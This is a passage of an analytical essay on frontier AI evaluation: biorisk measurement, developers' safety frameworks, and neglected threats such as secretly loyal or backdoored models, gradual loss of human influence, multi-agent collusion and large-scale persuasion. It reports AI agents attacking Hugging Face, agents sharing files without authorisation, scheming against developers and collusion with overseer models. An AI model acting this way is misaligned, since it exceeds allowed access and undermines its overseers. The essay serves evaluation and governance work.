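Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, examined this dispute after Anthropic introduced stricter protections for Claude Opus 4. They reviewed the biological evaluations of eight AI companies and concluded that these gave no strong evidence that a model could enable an amateur to make a biological weapon. They argued that a high score on a good benchmark is ambiguous, although a low one would have been reassuring. They still thought Anthropic was largely justified, because the evidence couldn't rule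 the danger out.

Ho and Berg also doubted that the physical obstacles were as decisive as sceptics claim. Expert virologists don't seem to consider manual skill substantially more important than the other obstacles, and many people already have access to suitable laboratories. Tacit knowledge includes more than manual skill, so someone who considers tacit knowledge the main obstacle should still worry somewhat more when models do well on these tests.

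A calculation, again with invented numbers, shows how much the person a threat model assumes matters. If success requires knowledge, manual skill and a laboratory, we can estimate the chance of success by multiplying the chances that the person has each.

| Person | Manual skill | Laboratory | Success without AI (knowledge 0.2) | Success with AI (knowledge 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained biologist | 0.8 | 0.9 | 14.4% | 57.6% |
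| Novice | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.1% | 0.4% |

The model makes both people four times as likely to succeed, but it adds 43 percentage points to the biologist's chance of success and only 0.3 to the novice's. An evaluator who reports "a fourfold increase" without saying for whom leaves out most of the important information. However, there are far more novices than biologists. If more than 144 novices attempted an attack for every trained biologist who did, the model would add more successful attacks by novices than by biologists.

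The sceptics and their opponents may therefore both be right, but about different people. We would learn more about novices from a laboratory study than from another written test, but the study could still mislead. Ho and Berg note that supplying the laboratory removes an obstacle that a real attacker would face. The study may also end long before a determined attacker would give up. A written test may already be quite informative about trained biologists, though an evaluator would learn more by watching them use the model on their own problems.

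### The case for sticking to the same threats

One objection to having evaluators use different threat models is that experts are scarce, as the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges. Five good biosecurity experts spread over five threats might produce five poor tests. Some tests also require infrastructure and skills that are uncommon outside the major AI companies. OpenAI gives this reason in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) for asking outsiders to review its methods rather than repeat its attempts to fine-tune an open-weight model for harmful purposes.

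This is a serious objection to dividing up an experienced team, but it matters less for a new evaluator choosing what to study, since a mediocre test of a neglected threat can add more than a third good test of a familiar one. Outside experts can also contribute a threat model without building a test suite. For GPT-5, OpenAI invited biology specialists to try their own scenarios on a version of the model that doesn't refuse, and to rate how much its answers would help a novice. This is less rigorous than a benchmark, but it is an easy way to find out whether the benchmark leaves out something that worries the specialists.

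Another objection is that using different threat models makes results impossible to compare. METR's time horizon, Apollo's rate of falsified data and SecureBio's virology score have no common unit, so nobody can combine them to judge which of two models is safer overall. If every evaluator ran the same tests, a regulator could at least rank the models. The Frontier Model Forum notes that the lack of technical standards already makes outside assessments hard to compare.

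Evaluators can use the same tests and still produce figures that are hard to compare. Irregular's first report on Sol gives success rates of 98% on simulated network attacks, 91% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and 56% on evading detection. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives Sol 94%, 85% and 51% in the same categories. Chance or a change in the tasks or set-up could explain the drop, but a reader who compared Astra's new scores with Sol's old ones would underestimate the improvement.

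Developers also describe the same tests differently. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared developers' reports with STREAM, the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests. OpenAI's report on o3 at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for one benchmark and only 8 of 22 for another. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro met at most 5 of 19 for any test. Some developers also used different versions of SecureBio's virology test, so their results weren't necessarily comparable.

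Ho and Berg found a particularly confusing example in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4. Anthropic compared how well people could plan to acquire a biological weapon when they had the model and when they had only the internet. The internet group scored 25%, and Anthropic set its threshold for significant additional risk at five times that baseline, which would be 125%. That could make sense if scores can exceed 100%, but Anthropic did not give the range. A sentence giving it would have helped readers understand the figure, whereas using the same threat model as Anthropic would not have.

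Evaluators can therefore use the same reporting format even if their threat models differ. Besides the usual details of the test, each report could state who causes the harm, by which steps and against which defences, and what result would have changed the evaluator's conclusion. METR and SecureBio could both report on Sol this way, though their tests have almost nothing in common. One evaluator can compare models over time by running the same test on each, even if no other evaluator runs it.

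Finally, using different threat models makes more work for developers. For Sol, OpenAI disabled its biological filters for SecureBio, and Irregular tested the model without the released product's cyber safeguards. Each new threat model may require another special version, another legal agreement and more explanation from staff who are busy with the release. A developer with few staff to spare might then give each evaluator less of their time.

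Developers may do better to replace some overlapping external evaluations with tests of other threats than to add new evaluations. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* found that developers carry out about two-thirds of the evaluations in their system cards themselves, so an outsider who repeats one of those tests mainly checks the developer's work. Some of that checking is necessary, especially near a danger threshold, and Thurnherr and colleagues see repetition by several independent groups as part of building a science of evaluation. But when two outsiders have already checked the same claim, the developer's time is probably better spent helping a third test something else. If all evaluators described their threat models in the same format, developers could also see which threats several of them were testing and which nobody was.

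## How unconventional threat models are left out

Many threats are left out before an evaluator starts work. Developers write safety frameworks that name a few kinds of risk, and lawmakers, funders and test designers then focus on mostly the same ones. By the time a developer invites an outside evaluator to test a model, both usually know which risks the test will cover.

### From a framework to a system card

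OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists five criteria that a risk must meet before the capability behind it becomes a "Tracked Category", which OpenAI measures for each release the framework covers. There must be a plausible route to the harm, and OpenAI must be able to build or adopt tests that closely track the danger. The harm must also be severe, new compared with what people could do without frontier AI, and either immediate or impossible to repair. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

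Each criterion is sensible, but the one about measurement keeps threats that nobody can measure off the list, which gives people less reason to develop ways of measuring them. OpenAI partly addresses this with "Research Categories", for which it promises to develop threat models and tests. These categories are long-range autonomy, sandbagging, autonomous replication, the undermining of safeguards, and nuclear and radiological weapons. OpenAI makes no such promise for threats on neither list.

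Lawmakers have borrowed from these frameworks. Anthropic published the first in 2023, and 11 other companies have followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by the research institute GovAI. GovAI considers the frameworks a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI rules. Legislators who borrow a company's categories benefit from years of expert thought but also copy any gaps. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists provisions for updates in all 12 developers' policies, so companies can fill a gap much faster than legislators can amend a statute.

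Funding probably narrows the choice of threat models further. Evaluators depend on a few funders, who can more easily judge a proposal if the risk it addresses already has an established threat model and a benchmark to improve on.

The developer then decides what access to give. OpenAI's framework provides for outside evaluation of capabilities only in the Tracked Categories. In what OpenAI calls open-ended independent evaluations, outside teams use their own methods to assess a particular capability, but they don't necessarily choose the capability. According to contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025, anything a tester discovers by using a non-public model is confidential. If a team testing an unreleased model's hacking ability noticed that the model favoured one political party, it would need OpenAI's permission to publish this before the model's release.

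OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing and the evaluations for each Tracked Category. The system card includes those results but usually doesn't list the threats that nobody tested.

Evaluators do test for some threats that are not on a developer's main list. Scheming is not one of OpenAI's Tracked Categories, yet Apollo Research tests OpenAI's models for it and OpenAI reports the results. It probably helped that Apollo had already built the tests.

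### What the frameworks cover

OpenAI (2026) published a second framework in May to explain how it meets legal requirements in California and the EU. The table compares both OpenAI documents with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and the four risks that developers must always assess under the EU's Code of Practice, as listed by CSET.

| Risk | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Anthropic | Google | EU Code |
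|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked | Three tiers | Two thresholds | Covered | Specified |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research only | Named, without tiers of their own | No threshold | Covered | Specified |
| Cyberattacks | Tracked | Three tiers | No threshold | Covered | Specified |
| Automated AI research | Tracked | Part of loss of control | Threshold | Covered | Not listed separately |
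| Misalignment or loss of control | Research only | Three tiers, mostly exploratory | Threshold | Covered, at a lower "tracked" level | Specified |
| Harmful manipulation | Dropped in 2025 | Named, without tiers | No threshold | Covered | Specified |

A developer may be addressing a risk even where this table shows a gap. Anthropic tests its models' hacking ability extensively, and it uses separate documents to cover legal requirements that go beyond its policy. But its risk reports only have to cover the threat models in the policy, so an outside reviewer may find nothing in a report about cyberattacks.

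OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in April 2025. It argued that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions and that the risk didn't meet its definition of severe harm. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI kept its ban on using its products for political campaigning and continued to investigate influence operations, but its main framework would no longer cover a rigged election that caused neither deaths nor enormous economic damage.

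Google, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025, along with new evaluations that involved human participants, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025).

OpenAI covers manipulation again in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, presumably because the EU's Code specifies this risk. But OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and has set no capability tiers for it, so outsiders still have no threshold to test against.

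Early drafts of the Code were broader and also listed the infringement of fundamental rights, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that in the final version, fundamental rights are among the broad types of risk that developers have to consider when they look for dangers beyond the four specified risks.

### Models trained to serve a hidden master

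A model has a secret loyalty if somebody has trained it to advance a particular actor's interests without its users knowing. For example, it might overlook evidence against a favoured official when it analyses intelligence. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* distinguishes a secret loyalty from a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave only when a specific trigger appears.

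The Foundation, an American think tank, is most concerned about models that the US government uses. The executive branch has good reason to check these models for loyalty to a foreign state or to the developer, but much less reason to check them for loyalty to itself. It also has power over developers through contracts, export licences for chips and antitrust enforcement. A company might do what it thinks officials want without being ordered to.

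According to the Foundation, no independent third party currently audits government models for such loyalties. It proposes an evaluator outside the executive branch, perhaps in the Government Accountability Office, which answers to Congress. Such an evaluator would avoid the most obvious conflict of interest, though the office would still need technical staff and access to the models. The Foundation goes too far when it says that every institution able to evaluate frontier models is in the executive branch, since METR now works inside two developers. But the existing assessments don't quite cover the threat. Apollo's assessment at OpenAI tests whether models secretly work against their developer, and a model secretly loyal to the developer's chief executive might pass.

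Anthropic's policy on highly automated research comes fairly close to addressing the risk that somebody plants a loyalty in a model. In it, Anthropic recommends that developers stop even their chief executives from getting around internal rules on how staff may use models. Anthropic also plans to search its development logs for suspicious conduct by insiders and for training data that conflict with its published principles for its models. But these measures are tied to its threshold for automated research, and somebody could plant a loyalty well before a model reaches that threshold.

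An evaluator could start by giving the model the same evidence of corruption against 20 officials, changing only the name, and checking whether its responses are milder for any of them. Anyone with access to the public product could run this test, but it would miss a loyalty that appears only in classified work or a backdoor with an unusual trigger.

A more thorough test would require the weights, the training data and records of who changed the training. In Anthropic's auditing game, querying the model was not enough on its own. Even full access would not guarantee detection, since a small number of poisoned documents can create a hidden trigger. The evaluator should also be independent of everyone the model might secretly serve, which could rule out a government institute in one case and a firm paid by the developer in another.

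### Gradual loss of human influence

People may hand decisions to AI one at a time, each for a good reason, until they can no longer steer the institutions that depend on AI. This can happen even if every model follows its instructions. The Foundation for American Innovation describes early steps of this kind in the US government, where staff use AI for background research, bill summaries and first drafts. Even a careful staff member may be influenced by which policy option the model lists first. None of this is alarming yet, and much of it probably improves the work.

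The threat fits OpenAI's criteria badly. The damage could be irreversible, which would meet one criterion, but it may cause no deaths, and testing one model for a few weeks could not measure the danger. None of the outside tests described in OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 Sol addressed the threat. Perhaps the nearest work by an evaluator is METR's study of Anthropic, which estimated how much AI had accelerated the company's research. The study shows how much Anthropic's staff depend on AI, but it was not designed to measure whether they could still work without it or recognise when it was wrong.

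A proper test would follow an organisation for years. Suppose hospital staff overruled an AI system's advice in 20% of cases at first and 2% three years later. The system may have improved, or the staff may have stopped checking. To find out which, an evaluator could plant mistakes in the advice, with precautions to protect patients. If staff caught 15 of 20 planted mistakes in the first year and only 5 of 20 in the third, they would have become worse at checking, however good the system was. The hospital could also switch the system off for a day to see what people could still do without it.

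The evaluator would need access to the developer's customers more than to the model, so a national audit office or a team of social scientists may be better placed than METR to do this work. The results would rarely help a developer decide whether to release a particular model. That is a fair reason to leave the subject out of a system card, though someone still needs to study it.

### Harms from many interacting agents

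The attack on Hugging Face involved hundreds of agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026), OpenAI published six reports on unexpected model behaviour in September 2026, including one on collaborating agents that shared files without authorisation. OpenAI warned that the reports describe individual cases and don't show how often such behaviour occurs.

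METR and Redwood Research studied the agents' cooperation after the July attack, but regular pre-release tests still mostly examine one agent at a time. Among the frameworks, OpenAI's comes closest to covering cooperation between agents, because its research category on undermining safeguards includes collusion with the models that oversee other models.

Tests of single agents can miss a danger that becomes likely in a large group. Suppose each agent has a one in 1,000 chance of starting an unauthorised collaboration, independently of the others. An evaluator who runs one agent 100 times has about a 10% chance of seeing it start one. With 1,200 agents, there is about a 70% chance that at least one starts a collaboration, and the others may then join in. An agent that would never start such a collaboration might readily join one, and an evaluator can't find this out by testing that agent alone.

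A useful test would put hundreds of agents on a sealed network, give them ordinary work and let some of them discover a way to communicate. The evaluator would vary the number of agents to see whether problems grow faster than the group does. The evaluator would also need complete logs and a more reliable way to read them than the Hugging Face investigators had.

Agents from different companies will also interact in real use, for instance when one firm's purchasing agent negotiates with another's sales agent. An agreement with a single developer gives an evaluator no special access to other developers' models. The evaluator could still test models from different developers together, but only once those models are publicly available.

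### Large-scale persuasion

OpenAI thinks monitoring models after release may be a better defence against manipulation than evaluating them beforehand. This is partly right, because a propaganda campaign may consist of thousands of harmless-looking messages from many accounts, and no test of a single conversation would reveal it. But the monitoring data belong to the developer, so outsiders would need access to them to check that the monitoring works.

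A test before release could show whether a new model is more persuasive than the last one. Outside researchers already run persuasion experiments, but OpenAI doesn't include persuasion in its examples of areas for independent evaluation, which are biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement and scheming.

Such experiments can be large and slow. Suppose half the participants agree with a statement beforehand, and an evaluator compares a group that talks to the model with one that doesn't. To have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of ten percentage points at the usual significance level, the evaluator needs about 400 people in each group. For a shift of two points, which could decide a close election, it needs about 9,800 in each. It should also question the participants again weeks later, because a change of mind may fade.

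The experiment requires consent, and the evaluator has to correct any false beliefs afterwards. People who know they're in a study may respond differently from voters who come across a persuasive stranger online. Persuasion is still probably the easiest of these four threats to bring into regular testing, because it has a measurable outcome, Google already evaluates it, and signatories of the EU's Code have to assess it.

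### How harm before release became a central concern

METR argued in January 2025 that a model can be dangerous inside the company before the public can use it. Someone could steal it, an employee could misuse it, or it could act on its own with access to the company's systems. Developers and evaluators had concentrated on testing models before public release, but any of these could happen before that testing ends.

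Developers had given the problem some attention. OpenAI's April 2025 framework covered important agents used only internally, and it required safeguards during development for models at its "Critical" level. But that level was very high, and OpenAI said at the time that none of its models had reached it.

METR then found a way to study the threat. Its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 covered internal models and wasn't tied to a release. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. In August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company couldn't rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released.

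OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) cited both events as reasons to strengthen monitoring, alignment and containment at every stage of training. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI was revising the Preparedness Framework and that its new monitoring added about 20% to its computing needs. Evaluators began working inside Anthropic and OpenAI that autumn.

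The frameworks now cover internal models, but unevenly. If Anthropic determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those it has already analysed publicly, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. Google requires a full assessment of critical capabilities only before a model's first external deployment. Its safeguards for automated research also apply to high-risk internal use, but those against misuse by people apply only to external deployment.

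Several things helped this threat gain attention. METR, an established evaluator that already had working relationships with the developers, argued for taking it seriously and could adapt methods it was using for other purposes. Then an attack with an identifiable victim made the danger hard to dispute. A hidden loyalty, however, might never be discovered, and a gradual loss of influence might never produce a single event that everyone recognises as a disaster. If evaluators wait for an incident before taking a threat seriously, they will tend to neglect the threats that are hardest to see.

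### When a short list is reasonable

Evaluators have good reasons to concentrate on a few risks. OpenAI estimates that a highly dangerous new biological agent could kill millions of people, so a small improvement in biological testing may be worth more than an entire programme on a milder harm. Experts are also scarce, and a poor test can do harm because a developer may cite a reassuring score on a persuasion test even if the test was unlikely to detect a problem.

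A longer list of risks also means more paperwork. According to ALLAI, the EU's Code requires developers to write risk scenarios for each systemic risk they identify. A company with 30 such risks might write 30 superficial scenarios instead of four good ones. Anthropic deliberately focuses its policy on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most.

The argument works best when a threat is left off the list because it is unlikely or fairly mild, and is much weaker when the reason is that the threat is hard to test or that the developer isn't the right organisation to test it. OpenAI moved nuclear weapons to its research categories partly because nobody can study them fully without classified information. That is reasonable for a company, but it means a government institute should study them.

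A short list of threats is also riskier when every developer and evaluator uses it, because they all leave out the same threats. A single developer can sensibly specialise if others cover the rest. Lists can also become outdated. OpenAI wrote its current criteria before its agents were attacking companies in groups, and criteria that were adequate for chatbots may not be enough for such agents.

### Letting evaluators choose part of the scope

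A developer could let each evaluator spend part of its time, such as a fifth, on a threat the evaluator chooses. In a 20-day evaluation, that would be four days, enough to try some scenarios and find out whether a larger study is worthwhile. SecureBio had four days with Astra, so a fifth would have been less than one day. The developer would also have to let the evaluator publish its findings, or at least name the threat it chose.

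Developers may object that letting evaluators choose what to test invites a search for anything embarrassing. They could reasonably limit the choice to severe harms and ask for a written threat model first. Evaluators will tend to choose subjects they already know, so they would probably uncover neglected biological and cyber threats more often than entirely new kinds of danger.

Anthropic could make an easier change by asking the external reviewers of its risk reports which severe risks each report should have covered but didn't. It has to state its criteria for selecting threat models in the reports, and under its policy the reviewers comment on the reports' reasoning, evidence and redactions. Reviewers can already raise omitted risks, but a standing question would make every reviewer consider them. A threat that several reviewers named independently would be a good candidate for the next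 round of tests.

### Reserving money for untested threats

A fund could set aside a fixed share of its money for threats that have no established test. If five developers each paid $10 million a year into the pooled fund that Koivula and Tlaie proposed, a tenth of the money would be $5 million a year. That would pay for 25 projects at $200,000 each, the smallest grant that Open Philanthropy expected to make for research on evaluation.

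The fund should expect most of the projects to fail. Applicants might also present vague worries as neglected threats. The fund could start with a small grant for a threat model that names the actor, the steps and an observation that would count against it, and pay for a test only if the threat model was convincing.

Research on gradual loss of influence may mainly lack funding, since researchers could themselves negotiate access with hospitals or ministries. Funding would help much less with research on secret loyalties, because the developer controls the evidence.

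### Protecting uninvited researchers

Researchers can also test public products without an invitation, but they risk losing their accounts or being sued if they try to get past the safeguards. A safe harbour is a promise not to ban or sue researchers who do this in good faith and follow set rules. Speakers at an October 2024 workshop called for legal and technical protections of this kind, according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024).

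Software security researchers already have some legal protection. Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council told the workshop that the law also needs to cover research on other AI risks, such as discrimination and harmful outputs. This matters for unconventional threats, because a researcher who shows that a model favours one politician hasn't found a security flaw in the usual sense. Geiger added that examples of researchers being deterred would be very helpful in making the case.

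Researchers who find a flaw also need to know whom to tell. Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, said that rules for disclosing AI flaws were far less settled than those for software. If a flaw in a model affects every company that builds on the model, it isn't clear whether the researcher should warn only the developer or all of those companies too. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face presented a scheme for coordinated disclosure that includes a process for settling disputes.

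A safe harbour should have conditions, since a criminal could claim to be doing research. Researchers should have to avoid harming real people and systems, report dangerous findings privately first, and still get consent for persuasion experiments. A safe harbour would help most with persuasion, interacting agents and the simpler tests for secret loyalty, all of which researchers can study through public products. It would not give them access to training data or unreleased models.

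### Duties to look for unlisted risks

The EU's Code already requires developers to look beyond the four specified risks for others, such as threats to public health, safety and fundamental rights. But developers conduct this search and judge the results themselves. A company that would rather not test for a risk can conclude that it isn't systemic, and an outside evaluator may never hear of it.

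Regulators could strengthen the duty by requiring developers to publish the risks they considered and rejected, with reasons. OpenAI gave its reasons for dropping persuasion, so critics could dispute the decision. A published list would let evaluators and funders dispute other exclusions, and let regulators see which threats every company had rejected. Entries that described a new way to cause harm might have to stay confidential.

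Developers can also find unlisted risks by watching what their models do. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced a process for investigating and disclosing unexpected behaviour. Employees can flag a case without first fitting it into a Tracked Category, so the process can reveal problems that nobody had thought to test for. But OpenAI decides which cases to publish, and employees will mostly notice strange behaviour by particular models. They are unlikely to flag a model that does what its users ask while those users gradually lose the ability to manage without it.
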